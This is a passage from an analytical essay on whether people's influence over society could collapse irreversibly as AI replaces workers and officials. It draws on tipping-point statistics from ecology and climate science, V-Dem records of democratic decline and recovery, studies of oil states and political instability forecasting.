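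Ownership is also far more concentrated than the ability to work. Growiec and colleagues cite Gini coefficients of 0.42 for US incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means one person has everything. They favour spreading ownership of capital or paying a basic income from capital taxes. Bond and Kremens (2024), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, also favour a tax-funded basic income if all national income flows to capital owners. Both remedies could narrow income gaps, but only share ownership might also give people voting rights in companies.

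People who earn little can still have influence, because they can vote or revolt. In the model in *Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026), automation raises capital's share of income, which makes a successful revolt more likely. A state that represents capital owners therefore prefers to restrain automation. It can also pay workers more or repress them, and either response allows more automation. The same labour share could thus occur in a society where workers had forced the state to share wealth or in one where the state had repressed them.

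A tipping point would require the loss of influence to speed up its own causes. This could happen through politics if workers who lose some bargaining power also lose the ability to protect what remains. Kulveit and colleagues describe another possibility, in which people and firms stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace. Suppose students train as translators only if they expect employers to hire them, and employers keep hiring only if enough good applicants appear. With the same technology, the profession could then be bistable, meaning that it could remain either full of trained people or automated with none. Once it was automated, cheaper training alone might not bring it back.

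### Measurements that would tell the models apart

The current labour share is a poor guide because it can stay high until shortly before a collapse. Changes in the following quantities would be more informative.

| Quantity | What it would help to distinguish |
|---|---|
| The ratio of wages to capital income as AI gets cheaper | Whether AI replaces workers or complements them |
| How fast the share of tasks only people can do shrinks, compared with growth in capital | Lasting wage growth or a collapse in Korinek and Suh's model |
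| Wages in occupations whose last human task AI has just mastered | Restrepo's smooth transition or his sudden drops |
| Enrolment in training for jobs that AI might take | Whether people abandon skills before the jobs disappear, as the feedback from expectations requires |
| Taxes that households pay minus the benefits they receive | Whether the state still depends on its citizens for revenue |

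The second of these matters most for locating a threshold and is probably the hardest to measure. Jones and Tonetti estimated past automation by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over, a measurement they call "heroic". In their main estimate for US private business, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

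## Statistical warning signs before abrupt change

The labour share can stay high until shortly before a collapse, and so could other measures of human influence. In the toy equation, influence is still at 0.6 when pressure reaches 0.24, just short of the tipping point at 0.25. Ecologists and climate scientists therefore study how a system fluctuates as well as its level. They look for critical slowing down, in which a system takes longer and longer to recover from small disturbances as it nears some kinds of tipping point. If human influence behaved like this, observers could notice growing danger without knowing where the tipping point was.

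### Slower recovery in the toy society

A small shock to the toy society leaves a gap between influence and its stable level. The gap then closes at a rate proportional to its size, and the constant of proportionality is the recovery rate. It equals the slope of x²(1 − x) − px at the stable level, with the sign reversed:

recovery rate = 3x² − 2x + p = x(2x − 1)

The second form substitutes p = x(1 − x), which holds at the stable level. The rate falls from 0.48 at a pressure of 0.16 to 0.12 at a pressure of 0.24, and reaches zero at the tipping point, where x is 0.5.

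Slow recovery can be detected in ordinary readings. If small random shocks hit the society constantly, each reading still contains much of the previous one. The correlation between successive readings, or autocorrelation, is e^(−recovery rate) for readings one time unit apart. Variance is inversely proportional to the recovery rate, because when recovery is slow, new shocks arrive before the society has absorbed the earlier ones.

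| Pressure | Stable level | Recovery rate | Time to close half the gap | Autocorrelation | Variance (1 at p = 0.16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 1.0 | 0.49 | 0.7 |
| 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 1.4 | 0.62 | 1 |
| 0.21 | 0.7 | 0.28 | 2.5 | 0.76 | 1.7 |
| 0.24 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 5.8 | 0.89 | 4 |
| 0.249 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 21 | 0.97 | 14 |

Between pressures of 0.16 and 0.24, influence falls by a quarter while its variance quadruples. The last row assumes extremely small shocks. Larger ones would push influence past the point of no return, which by then is only 0.06 below the stable level.

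Fluctuations in influence could help show whether a cliff lies ahead, which the level of influence alone can't do. In the version of the toy equation without a cliff, where renewal is x(1 − x), the recovery rate is 1 − p. As pressure p rises from 0.16 to 0.24, the recovery rate falls only from 0.84 to 0.76, and autocorrelation hardly changes. An observer who saw so little change would have some reason to think that no cliff was near.

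A large change in the recovery rate would be less informative, because the rate also eventually falls to 0.12 in the version without a cliff, at a pressure of 0.88, while influence fades smoothly towards zero. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, likewise warn that the signs can precede non-catastrophic changes, so they don't identify the type of transition.

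### From a series of readings to a warning

The most direct test is to disturb a system slightly and time its recovery. This requires a well-defined disturbance and a clear idea of the system's normal state. *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (Dakos, Boulton and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers often lack both. They usually look for changes in a series of routine readings instead.

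In *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012) demonstrated the procedure on a simulated resource under increasingly heavy grazing. The resource collapsed at about step 970 of 1,000, and they kept only the readings from before the collapse. They then subtracted a smoothed version of the series to remove its trend, because a trend makes successive readings similar even in a system that recovers quickly. Finally, they calculated autocorrelation and standard deviation (the square root of variance) within a sliding window of 485 readings.

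Kendall's τ measured whether each indicator was rising. It compares every pair of values and runs from −1, if the later value is always lower, to 1, if it is always higher. Autocorrelation had a τ of 0.944, so the later value was higher in about 97% of pairs.

That score is weaker evidence than it looks, because neighbouring windows share nearly all their readings, so the indicator moves smoothly and can climb for a long time by chance. Testing the trend therefore requires a null model, a version of the system with similar short-term memory that isn't approaching an abrupt change. Dakos and colleagues fitted one, generated 1,000 artificial series from it and counted how many had an equally strong trend. The proportion was at most 0.1% for autocorrelation but 7.3% for standard deviation, above the usual 5% cutoff. Skewness, a measure of lopsidedness that some researchers also use as a warning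 sign, did no better than chance.

This test was about as favourable as possible, with a known tipping point, a gradual approach and nearly a thousand evenly spaced readings. Even so, one of the two main indicators did not pass at the original settings, although it passed at most others. With too little smoothing, the subtracted curve followed the data so closely that it removed the fluctuations of interest, and the trend in standard deviation sometimes turned negative. An analyst who tries many settings can often find one that produces a warning, so a monitoring programme would have to fix its settings in advance and report how much the result depends on them.

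### Yeast, lakes and ancient climates

Marten Scheffer and colleagues brought these ideas to a wide audience in a 2009 review. Their evidence included climate records from the distant past, in which autocorrelation rose before each of eight abrupt shifts. Such records show that the climate changed abruptly, but not what kind of tipping point it crossed, if any.

Laboratory yeast provides a cleaner test, because experimenters can find the tipping point themselves. For *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point* (2012), Dai, Vorselen and colleagues grew yeast in sucrose. Yeast cells break sucrose down outside their walls, so each cell feeds partly on sugar its neighbours have broken down, and a sparse population grows poorly. Every day the researchers moved a small fraction of each population, such as one part in 750, into fresh sucrose. A higher dilution factor had the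 same effect as a higher death rate and corresponds to pressure in the toy equation.

At a dilution factor of 250, every population survived. Between 500 and 1,600, only populations that started above a critical density survived. Above that range, all of them collapsed. Dai and colleagues measured both the stable density and the critical density, and saw the two converge. They also exposed populations to salt for one day. Those at low dilution factors recovered, but those at higher ones, closer to the tipping point, went extinct.

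Dai and colleagues found the warning signs that theory predicts when they tracked at least 46 populations for five days at each dilution factor. The standard deviation of population density more than doubled as the tipping point approached, and its ratio to average density grew more than fourfold. Both measures began to rise markedly at a dilution factor of about 1,000, well before the collapse. The time over which fluctuations stayed correlated rose from less than two days to more than a week. Skewness showed no systematic change.

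The estimated correlation time of more than a week is longer than the five days of readings used to calculate it. The researchers could estimate it only because they had dozens of copies of the same population. They also kept each copy at a fixed dilution factor and let it settle, so they never had to detect a signal in a single population while its conditions worsened. Forecasters have only one copy of a national government to observe, and its conditions keep changing.

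In an experiment published in 2011, Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added largemouth bass to a lake dominated by smaller fish and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Krueger and colleagues report that variance and autocorrelation rose, and recovery slowed, more than a year before the food web completed its shift. In another lake experiment, researchers stopped adding nutrients once the indicators crossed preset bounds, and a developing algal bloom receded. This is the strongest result for using these methods in practice, because the researchers acted on a warning before they knew the outcome.

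Warning indicators have performed worse outside experiments. In five well-documented shifts in natural lakes, they often gave warnings, sometimes years ahead, but they agreed poorly with one another, so an observer at the time would have had to decide which to rely on.

Machine learning can combine many clues. In 2021, Thomas Bury and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated systems, some of which were approaching a tipping point, to detect patterns beyond autocorrelation and variance. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes note that such networks can find precursors that simple statistics miss. How well the networks work on other systems depends on how closely the simulations resemble those systems. Researchers can write plausible equations for lakes and fisheries, but the equations for human influence are still guesses, and any errors in them would carry over to a network trained on them.

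### Forecasting a date for the Atlantic circulation

Signs of slowing suggest that a tipping point may be approaching. Saying when it will arrive is a much stronger claim, and the best-known attempt to do so concerns the Atlantic overturning circulation. This system of currents carries warm, salty water north, where it cools and sinks. The salt helps the water sink by making it denser. A weaker flow brings less salt, which can weaken the flow further. Meltwater from Greenland adds to the danger by diluting the salt.

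In 2023, Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen forecast that the Atlantic overturning circulation would collapse around 2057, with a 95% range from 2025 to 2095. Scientists have measured the flow continuously only since 2004, so the Ditlevsens used sea-surface temperatures going back to 1870 as a substitute. They fitted the simplest equation with this kind of tipping point to the changing fluctuations in the temperature record, then extrapolated to when the circulation would become unstable.

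Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues objected in 2024 that the uncertainties were too large to predict any such date. The forecast assumes that the simple equation is right, that past trends will continue, and that temperatures in one region represent the whole circulation. Old temperature records also have gaps, and the methods for filling them can themselves change variance and autocorrelation. When Ben-Yami's team repeated the forecast with different datasets and temperature indices, the predicted dates ranged from 2050 to 8065.

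The objection is only to the date, and the circulation could still be close to a tipping point. Dakos and colleagues (2024) cite the Ditlevsens' paper among studies showing that tipping points in the modern climate may be close. Krueger and colleagues (2026) still treat the circulation as a particularly important candidate for tipping. But they find that as researchers move from lakes to biomes to the whole Earth system, confidence in the mechanisms declines less than confidence that the thresholds exist or where they lie. Similarly, researchers have found statistical warning signs for the Amazon forest as a whole but have observed actual tipping only in particular regions.

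Estimates of when a tipping point will arrive can be badly wrong even in the toy society, where the readings can be perfect. Suppose pressure rises by 0.001 a year, and an observer measures recovery rates of 0.48 at a pressure of 0.16 and 0.28 at 0.21. A straight line through those two rates reaches zero 70 years after the second measurement. In theory, it is better to extrapolate the square of the rate, which falls in a nearly straight line close to this kind of tipping point. That gives 26 years, but the correct answer is 40. A real observer would also have noisy readings and couldn't measure pressure directly or check the equation.

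### False alarms and missed alarms

Dakos and colleagues (2024) found 229 papers that applied warning signs to real data. About 68% reported that the signs worked, 25% had mixed results, 5% were inconclusive and 3% reported failure. The reviewers advise caution because journals favour positive results and most of the researchers already knew that a shift had occurred. The choice of indicator is another reason for doubt, since the papers used 65 different ones, 44 of which appeared only once, and the rarely used indicators had the best results.

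In 2012, Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings identified a subtler problem that arises when researchers select systems because they collapsed. If many copies of the toy society are held at a constant pressure of 0.16, none is approaching the tipping point, but a few will collapse through a long run of bad luck. On the way down, those few pass through the region around the point of no return, where renewal and erosion nearly cancel and influence changes slowly. Their last readings are therefore similar to one another and far from the average, which raises both autocorrelation and variance. A researcher who examined only the collapsed copies could find a convincing warning of a tipping point, even though the pressure had never moved closer to it. To learn how often the same pattern appears without a collapse, the researcher would also need to examine the copies that survived.

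Larger shocks can also cause a false alarm. If the shocks hitting the toy society double in size, variance quadruples, just as it does when pressure rises from 0.16 to 0.24. But autocorrelation stays at 0.62, so checking both indicators reveals the false alarm. That check fails if the shocks also become more persistent. The Amazon has had three "1-in-100-year" droughts since 2005, and Dakos and colleagues (2024) recommend looking for warning signs in the rainfall as well as in the forest. If both show them, the weather may be responsible. This test is imperfect because the forest produces part of its own rain.

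Missed alarms have several causes. A single disaster can tip a society that is far from its tipping point, so earlier data would show nothing unusual. If pressure rises faster than a system can respond, the loss of stability doesn't have time to show up in the system's fluctuations, although models suggest that tipping caused by rapid change does give a warning in some cases. In 2010, Alan Hastings and Derin Wysham showed that model ecosystems with complicated, chaotic dynamics can shift without any of the usual signs.

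The standard indicators can even change in the opposite direction, making a system look safer as it nears a transition. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe models with "critical speeding up", in which recovery becomes faster and variance and autocorrelation fall as the transition approaches. In one of them, changing conditions narrow the range of states from which the system can recover, without weakening the forces that pull it back.

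Collective behaviour can change abruptly without any statistical warning. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled crowds in which each person joins once a certain number of others, called that person's threshold, have joined. Suppose 100 people are deciding whether to protest. One has a threshold of 0, two have a threshold of 2, and the rest have thresholds of 3, 4, 5 and so on up to 99. One person protests and no one else joins. If one of the people with a threshold of 2 becomes willing to join after only one other, that person joins, then the next, and soon all 100 are protesting. The average threshold has fallen by only 0.01. Attendance was 1 every day before the change, so its variance and autocorrelation could not have given any warning. The same mechanism could cause people to lose or recover influence over society suddenly.

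### Too few readings, and people who read them

Most statistics about economies and governments are annual, and many series are short. If a unit of time in the toy model is a year, an observer with 30 annual readings could compare the first 15 with the last 15. The standard error of an autocorrelation ρ estimated from n readings is roughly √((1 − ρ²)/n). Even if pressure had jumped from 0.16 to 0.24 between the two halves, autocorrelation would rise by 0.27 with a standard error of 0.24, which nobody could distinguish from chance. For the rise to be twice its standard error, each half would need about 46 readings, or 92 years of data in total, but chatbots have been in wide use only since late 2022.

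Long windows also delay the warning. If pressure rises by 0.001 a year, the true autocorrelation passes 0.8 about 28 years before the tipping point. A window of 46 annual readings mixes recent years with much earlier ones, so its estimate would reach 0.8 only about a decade before the tipping point. More frequent data would help if they captured the same process. Daily opinion polls provide plenty of readings, but they mostly reflect short-term reactions to the news if the relevant recovery takes years, as it might when a union rebuilds its membership.

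A change in a statistical agency's definitions can produce a false warning sign. Suppose a new definition shifts a series by two standard deviations halfway through a long window. If nobody corrects for the shift, measured autocorrelation rises from 0.62 to about 0.81 and variance doubles, so both indicators would signal danger even though society has not changed. Better measurement can also produce a false warning. If survey error falls from half of the measured variance to a fifth, autocorrelation rises from 0.31 to 0.50. Variance falls in that case, which gives the analyst a clue that the warning may be false.

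The choice of series matters as much as its length. In the model by Park and colleagues, delegation is a better series to monitor than test scores. With their baseline rates, a small burst of extra delegation among fully capable people takes about 9 steps to shrink by half when AI capability is 0.85, and about 28 steps when it is 0.95. Nobody knows which series would give a similar warning for influence over a government.

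Unlike yeast, people also respond to warnings. Traders exploit reliable market patterns until they disappear, so warning signs in financial data are inconsistent. Rising volatility has preceded some market shifts, and unusual calm has preceded others. A government that saw a credible warning that its citizens were losing influence might act on it, as the researchers did at the lake. If no collapse followed, critics could call the warning a false alarm, and without a comparison case nobody could prove them wrong. A government that benefited from the decline could instead stop publishing the data used to detect it.

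### Attempts on political data

About 12% of the papers that Dakos and colleagues (2024) reviewed came from the social sciences, covering finance and shifts in areas such as politics, social behaviour and transport. None of these papers reported that warning signs had failed. Ecology, where researchers have tried the methods most often, had the most reported failures. Warning signs are unlikely to work more reliably in politics than in lakes, so the lack of reported failures in the social sciences probably reflects which results researchers published.

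Chung, Chew and Lai (2016), in *Critical Transitions in Public Opinion*, studied support for the parties in American presidential elections. They detected a single irreversible transition, in 1991, after which a party that regained its former attractiveness did not regain its popularity, which would be hysteresis in a political system. They also found critical slowing down around the transition. But they looked for it in hindsight, and one transition in one country can't show how often the same signs appear without a transition. The result also concerns support for parties, and voters who abandon a party for good may be exercising their influence rather than losing it.

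Slowing down in a democracy might also warn that politics is about to start swinging back and forth. *Entrenched time delays versus accelerating opinion dynamics* (2017) models voters who react to policy and governments that take time to respond. Without any delay, the system is always stable. With a one-year delay, it becomes unstable if opinions shift in less than about seven months, and for delays of one to four years the threshold is between 7 and 15 months. Recovery times grow without limit near the threshold, as they do in the toy equation, but beyond it politics swings back and forth instead of settling in a low state. An observer who measured only the slowing could conclude that voters no longer matter when they are in fact reacting too quickly.

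Researchers have had more success locating social thresholds by comparing many places. The classic case is American neighbourhoods, where white residents moved out once the share of black residents passed a certain level. Krueger and colleagues recount that early studies found no universal tipping point. Later studies found that the threshold differed between cities and varied with racial attitudes, which changed over time. A threshold estimated for one city in 1970 would therefore have been a poor guide to another city, or to the same city in 2010.

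Comparing many institutions could also make up for short records. Suppose 100 town councils each had 15 annual readings before a large rise in pressure and 15 after it. If the councils' fluctuations were independent, the standard error of the change in autocorrelation would drop from 0.24 for a single council to about 0.02 for the average of all 100, and an average rise of 0.27 would be clear. National shocks and AI systems used by many of the councils would weaken this advantage because they would make the councils fluctuate together.

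Such a comparison could rank councils by how slowly they recover. Ecologists already rank similar ecosystems this way to decide which need attention first, without claiming to know how close any of them is to a threshold. Finding the threshold requires cases on both sides of it. Rocha and colleagues give the example of coastal waters, where many fish die once oxygen falls below 2 millilitres per litre. Biologists know that figure because they have observed these waters with oxygen levels above and below it.

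## What history shows about citizens losing and regaining power

Citizens have lost influence over their governments more than 200 times since 1900, and they have often regained it. Because this record includes both recoveries and failures to recover, it can be used to look for a level of democracy below which people can no longer regain their influence. If such a level existed, few countries should have recovered after falling below it.

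### How researchers code a democratic decline

Most of the evidence comes from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project at the University of Gothenburg that collects ratings from more than 4,200 scholars and other experts. Its Electoral Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and covers free elections, voting rights, and freedom of speech and association. *Episodes of regime transformation* (Maerz, Edgell and colleagues, 2023) divides each country's scores into episodes. A decline starts when the score falls by at least 0.01 in a year, and counts as an episode of "autocratization" if the total fall reaches 0.10. The episode ends when the score rises by 0.03 in one year or by 0.10 over five years, or when five years pass without a change of at least 0.01. The same rules in reverse identify democratization. The study found 680 episodes of both kinds between 1900 and 2019, of which 32% took a country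 across the line between democracy and autocracy.

The minimum of 0.10 prevents small errors in the ratings from counting as declines. It also excludes declines that people stopped early, which makes declines in general look more dangerous. In a 2025 policy brief from V-Dem, Marina Nord and Staffan Lindberg report that democracy broke down in about 80% of the episodes that began in democracies. That share would be lower if the count included cases such as a government that lost an election after lowering its country's score by 0.08.

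A country whose score falls slowly, by 0.01 a year, appears on the list only after ten years. V-Dem now dates Cambodia's current decline from 2015 and Croatia's from 2012, but both were new to the list in Nord, Altman and colleagues' *Democracy Report 2026*. Anyone who waited for the listing before acting in either country would have started a decade or more after the decline began.

### How often countries recovered

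In *When Autocratization is Reversed*, Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024) examined 204 declines in democracy that had ended by 2022. In 98 of them (48%), a substantial recovery began within five years of the end of the decline. The share was 42% before the mid-1990s and 70% afterwards. In 91 of these 98 turnarounds, the country's democracy score finished above its original level or less than 0.10 below it. The published version (2025), which adds another year of data, reports 102 turnarounds, or 52% of declines. Of these turnarounds, 90% restored or improved on the original level of democracy.

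The loss of democracy could therefore be reversed. Of the 44 turnarounds that began in democracies, 39 included a period of autocracy, and almost all of those countries became democracies again. Even the complete loss of competitive elections was often reversible. About two thirds of all turnarounds included a period of closed autocracy, in which a country holds no multiparty elections for its executive.

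On average, the score in a turnaround fell by 0.24 over 2.9 years, stayed low for 2.4 years, and then rose by 0.27 over 3.7 years. Getting back therefore took about twice as long as the decline. The longer return is not evidence of hysteresis, which concerns how far the pressure has to fall before a system recovers, because nobody measured the pressure in these cases. Once recovery began, it was also nearly as fast as the decline, at about 0.07 a year compared with 0.08.

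Seven turnarounds left a country substantially less democratic than before. Their declines were longer and deeper, lasting 5.6 years on average and lowering the score from 0.56 to 0.14. The score then recovered only to 0.30. Seven cases are too few to separate the effect of a long decline from that of a deep one. The 106 declines without a turnaround would be more informative, but Nord and colleagues leave the question of how they differed from the others to later research.

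According to the V-Dem brief, successful reversals tended to have independent courts, credible elections, a united opposition, mass protest and early action. The absence of these features does not reliably predict that a country will fail to recover. Mass protests, for example, have also led to more repression, and independent courts may survive because a government is weak. International conditions also matter. Nord and colleagues suggest that turnarounds were rarer during the Cold War partly because foreign powers supported authoritarian governments.

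### Whether ten years is a point of no return

The closest thing to a threshold in this research is ten years of decline. According to the V-Dem brief, no democracy that broke down has returned to its previous level after declining for more than ten years, with the possible exception of Bolivia. Nord and Lindberg conclude that reversal becomes nearly impossible after that point.

The absence of late recoveries is weaker evidence than it looks, because few declines in the turnaround group would last ten years even if the chance of recovery never fell. If a quarter of ongoing declines ended each year, however long they had lasted, and the chance that the ending was a turnaround stayed the same, the average decline would last four years, about what the brief reports for successful reversals. Only 6% would last more than ten years. About 46 of the 99 declines that began in democracies led to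 a breakdown and then a turnaround, so we would expect two or three of those turnarounds to follow a decline of more than ten years. By chance alone, we would see one or none about a quarter of the time.

The definition of a turnaround also leaves out recoveries that begin more than five years after the decline ends. Argentina's military took power in 1976 and gave it up in 1983, and the country has been a democracy ever since. But six years passed between the end of the decline and the start of the recovery, so V-Dem counts them as separate events. Chile and the Philippines also returned to democracy after long dictatorships. Nord and colleagues call the five-year limit arbitrary but reasonable, because most countries hold an election within that time. Ecologists also have to decide how long a change must last to count as a shift. Rocha and colleagues note that coral reef researchers expect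 a shift to last at least five years, while oceanographers expect decades.

Hungary is now a test of the ten-year claim. V-Dem dates the decline of its democracy from 2009 and classifies it as an autocracy from 2018. By the end of 2025, Hungary had lost 0.45 on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, which also covers courts and checks on the government, the largest fall of any country then in decline. In April 2026, voters ended Viktor Orbán's 16 years in power and gave Péter Magyar's party enough seats to change the constitution. Orbán conceded within three hours of the polls closing, according to Prospect's *The fight for Hungarian democracy is only just beginning* (2026).

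Removing a leader is only part of a recovery. Social Europe's *Orbán Is Gone, but His State Machine Remains* (2026) described senior officials, including the president, who remained loyal to Orbán and could obstruct reform. It also identified a conflict between repairing the damage quickly and respecting constitutional rules. In *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* (2026), Kim Lane Scheppele considered undoing the damage harder than winning the election. By September, Carothers judged in *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?* (2026) that the new government was moving ahead energetically despite occasional stumbles.

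Hungarians could still remove their government after 16 years, which is strong evidence against a general ten-year limit on that form of influence. It is too early to say whether the country's institutions will fully recover. Magyar has a majority large enough to change the constitution. Poland's reformers lacked one after their victory in 2023, and a president allied with the previous government could veto their laws.

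### Recoveries that did not last

A country can regain its old democracy score and soon lose it again. *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) examined whether countries that returned to democracy kept their recovered level for at least five years. Before 1994, about 82% did. Only two of the 21 recoveries since then lasted that long, in Mali and Malawi, and both countries stopped being democracies in the sixth year. Some of the other 19 may have been too recent to judge, but the difference is too large for that to explain it.

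Bianchi and colleagues attribute these relapses to officials and laws that remain from the authoritarian period, new leaders who find the extra powers useful, and worsening conditions for democracy worldwide. In Sri Lanka, Maithripala Sirisena won the presidency in 2015 by promising to limit its powers. In 2018 he dismissed the prime minister and tried to replace him with the former president, Mahinda Rajapaksa. Rajapaksa's brother won the next presidential election.

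But relapses can also be temporary. Protesters forced Rajapaksa's brother from office in 2022, and by 2025 Sri Lanka had its highest democracy score ever. A country that swings back and forth like this has neither secured democracy nor lost it irreversibly. In the toy equation, repeated swings could mean that the stable level is so close to the point of no return that ordinary shocks can push the country across it in either direction. They could equally mean that there is no point of no return and that some governments are simply more democratic than others.

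At the end of 2025, 44 countries were becoming less democratic and 18 more democratic. Twenty-eight of the 44 were democracies when their decline began, and democracy has since broken down in 15 of those 28. Ten of the 18 improving countries are recovering from an earlier decline, including Brazil and Poland, which reversed course before democracy broke down. Zambia recovered after a breakdown but is now slipping back. The number of declining countries has fallen from a record 50 in 2021, partly because some, including Russia and Türkiye, settled into stable autocracy and are no longer counted as declining.

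The V-Dem data fit a gradient better than a threshold. Longer and deeper declines seem harder to undo, but countries have recovered from almost every level of democracy. A threshold could still exist in something the index doesn't measure, such as how much a government depends on its citizens.

### States that live on oil

Oil states partly show what happens when governments depend less on their citizens. In 1970 the economist Hossein Mahdavy used Iran to develop the idea of a rentier state, one funded largely by income from abroad, such as oil revenue, rather than by taxes on what its citizens produce. Citizens who pay little tax have less reason to demand a say in government spending, and less to withhold if the government ignores them. The government can also use its income to buy the loyalty of the army and powerful families. Kulveit and colleagues contrast such states with the history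 described by Charles Tilly, in which governments became more responsive because they needed taxes and soldiers.

The political scientist Michael Ross tested the argument in a 2001 article, *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He compared countries' democracy scores with how much their economies had relied on oil exports five years earlier, allowing for differences in income, religion and past democracy. Countries that relied more on oil were less democratic, and the pattern was not limited to the Middle East. Ross also found some evidence for two other explanations, that oil pays for repression and that growth based on oil changes society less than growth based on industry.

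Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that such comparisons can make old differences between countries look like effects of oil. Most of the other differences between Kuwait and Denmark, for example, are older than the oil industry. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, they therefore used data from 1800 to 2006 to test whether each country became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. They found no such effect, and in many of their models greater reliance was associated with more democracy.

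Following a single country over time can miss harm caused by oil. An oil-rich monarchy that never changes contributes no evidence of harm, even if it would have become a democracy without the oil. Haber and Menaldo tried to address this by comparing resource-rich countries to resource-poor neighbours in the same region. That works only if, without oil, the resource-rich countries would have changed as their neighbours did.

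In 2014 Jørgen Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and argued that both sides could be right, because they found little sign of harm before the 1970s but a pronounced effect from about 1980. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then took over the industry and received the money. If this explanation is right, the political effect depends on who receives the income as well as on the amount. Menaldo still doubts that oil is the cause, and argued in a 2016 book that weak states turn to natural resources because they struggle to raise money in other ways.

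Oil discoveries are a better test than oil exports, because governments have less control over how much oil lies under their territory. In *More Oil, Less Democracy* (2011), Kevin Tsui estimated that discovering 100 billion barrels, roughly Iraq's original endowment, leaves a country's democracy score almost 20 percentage points below its trend after 30 years. This supports Ross, although politics also affects exploration.

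None of this work has established an income level at which the effect begins. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), Ross counts a country as an oil producer if its oil and gas income is at least $100 per person a year, in 2000 dollars. He used this cutoff to sort countries and did not estimate it as a tipping point. Much of his later statistical work uses the logarithm of oil income. Each doubling then has the same effect by assumption, so the results can't show whether there is a threshold.

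The evidence on oil is also more about dictatorships lasting than about democracies failing. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it has remained one while continuing to tax its citizens heavily. This is mildly reassuring for democracies that expect large revenues from AI, but Norway's government still needs its people to work, and a government with advanced AI might not.

One way to test whether citizens' loss of influence is irreversible is to see whether they regain it when oil income falls. The result can be hard to interpret, as it is in Algeria. Oil prices collapsed in 1986, and riots followed in 1988. Lower revenue had weakened the government enough to force a political opening, and a new constitution in 1989 allowed opposition parties. But the army was still strong enough to end the opening, and in January 1992 it cancelled an election that an Islamist party was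 winning.

### The record of forecasting political breakdown

Even without a known threshold, forecasters might identify the countries at greatest risk. The best-known attempt is *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), by Jack Goldstone and colleagues in the Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the US government. They studied civil wars, mass killings and sharp breakdowns of government between 1955 and 2003. They matched each country that became unstable with several that remained stable in the same year, then compared conditions in all of them two years before the instability began.

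The model used only four inputs: the type of political system, infant mortality compared with the world average, armed conflict in neighbouring countries, and state discrimination against minorities. It separated unstable from stable cases with over 80% accuracy. The type of political system was the strongest predictor. Instability was most likely in partial democracies split into hostile factions, and much less likely in full democracies and full autocracies. A single scale from autocracy to democracy would have hidden this pattern, because the risk peaks in the middle.

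An accuracy of 80% is less useful than it sounds, because instability is rare. Suppose three of 160 countries will become unstable, and the model classifies 80% of both groups correctly. It flags two or three of the countries that will become unstable, but also about 31 that will stay stable. Only about one warning in 14 is followed by instability. Such a list could help a government decide where to look more closely, but it would not justify treating every country on it as close to collapse.

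Goldstone and colleagues also fitted the model to data from before 1995 and tested it on the following decade, where it did well. In *The Future Is a Moving Target* (2020), Drew Bowlsby, Erica Chenoweth and colleagues found that the model's accuracy had peaked in that same decade and was relatively poor in more recent years. The Arab uprisings, which occurred in autocracies with fairly low predicted risk, explained only part of the decline. Two other forecasting models, one of nonviolent uprisings and one of armed conflict, had similar problems, apparently because the causes of instability had changed.

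The task force's model would also miss most slow losses of influence. It counts a political breakdown without violence only if a country's score drops by at least six points on a 21-point scale, a threshold that suits coups better than the gradual weakening of courts and newspapers. Other indicators, such as political polarization, might help with slow declines. Chong and Gradstein (2026) found in *Democratic Backsliding and Recovery* that polarization rises before democracies collapse and falls after countries democratize. To use it as a warning, forecasters would also need to know how often it rises in democracies that survive.

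### If governments no longer need people

Every government in this record still needed people to work, fight and administer, a limit that Kulveit and colleagues stress. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law, and lawmakers entered parliament and voted it down within hours. They succeeded partly because many soldiers and police officers carried out their orders half-heartedly. An automated force might have kept the lawmakers out.

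Past recovery rates are therefore a poor guide to a society in which AI has replaced soldiers, officials and workers. Even elections depend on people who will count the votes honestly and refuse to help a loser stay in power. If machines did these jobs, 48% could greatly overestimate how often declines would be reversed. The historical rates remain relevant while governments still rely on people for some of these jobs, but nobody knows how quickly the chance of recovery would fall as that reliance decreased.

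Other lessons depend less on whether governments need people. Small yearly losses of power can go unnoticed for a decade, and officials chosen by one government can obstruct the next. A forecasting model can also fail when the causes of instability change. AI would probably make that problem worse, because a model fitted to data from governments that needed people would have no examples of governments that didn't.

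The richest Gulf monarchies are perhaps the closest existing examples of states that don't need their citizens' work or taxes. Oil and gas pay for much of what the state does, and in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates foreigners make up roughly nine tenths of the workforce. Citizens are well off but have little say in government, much as in relative disempowerment. Kuwait's citizens had more influence through an elected National Assembly until the emir suspended it in 2024. These states were never full democracies, so they can't show whether a democracy would lose its freedoms if it stopped needing its citizens. The position of foreign workers does show that being needed is not enough to give people influence. They keep these economies running but have even less political power than citizens, partly because employers can replace them and governments can deport them.

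## Studies of people who rely on AI and then lose it

Researchers can give people AI help, take it away and test how well they work alone. They cannot remove AI from a whole society to see whether people's influence recovers. The studies of individuals measure skill rather than influence, and in most of the experiments people use AI for less than two hours.

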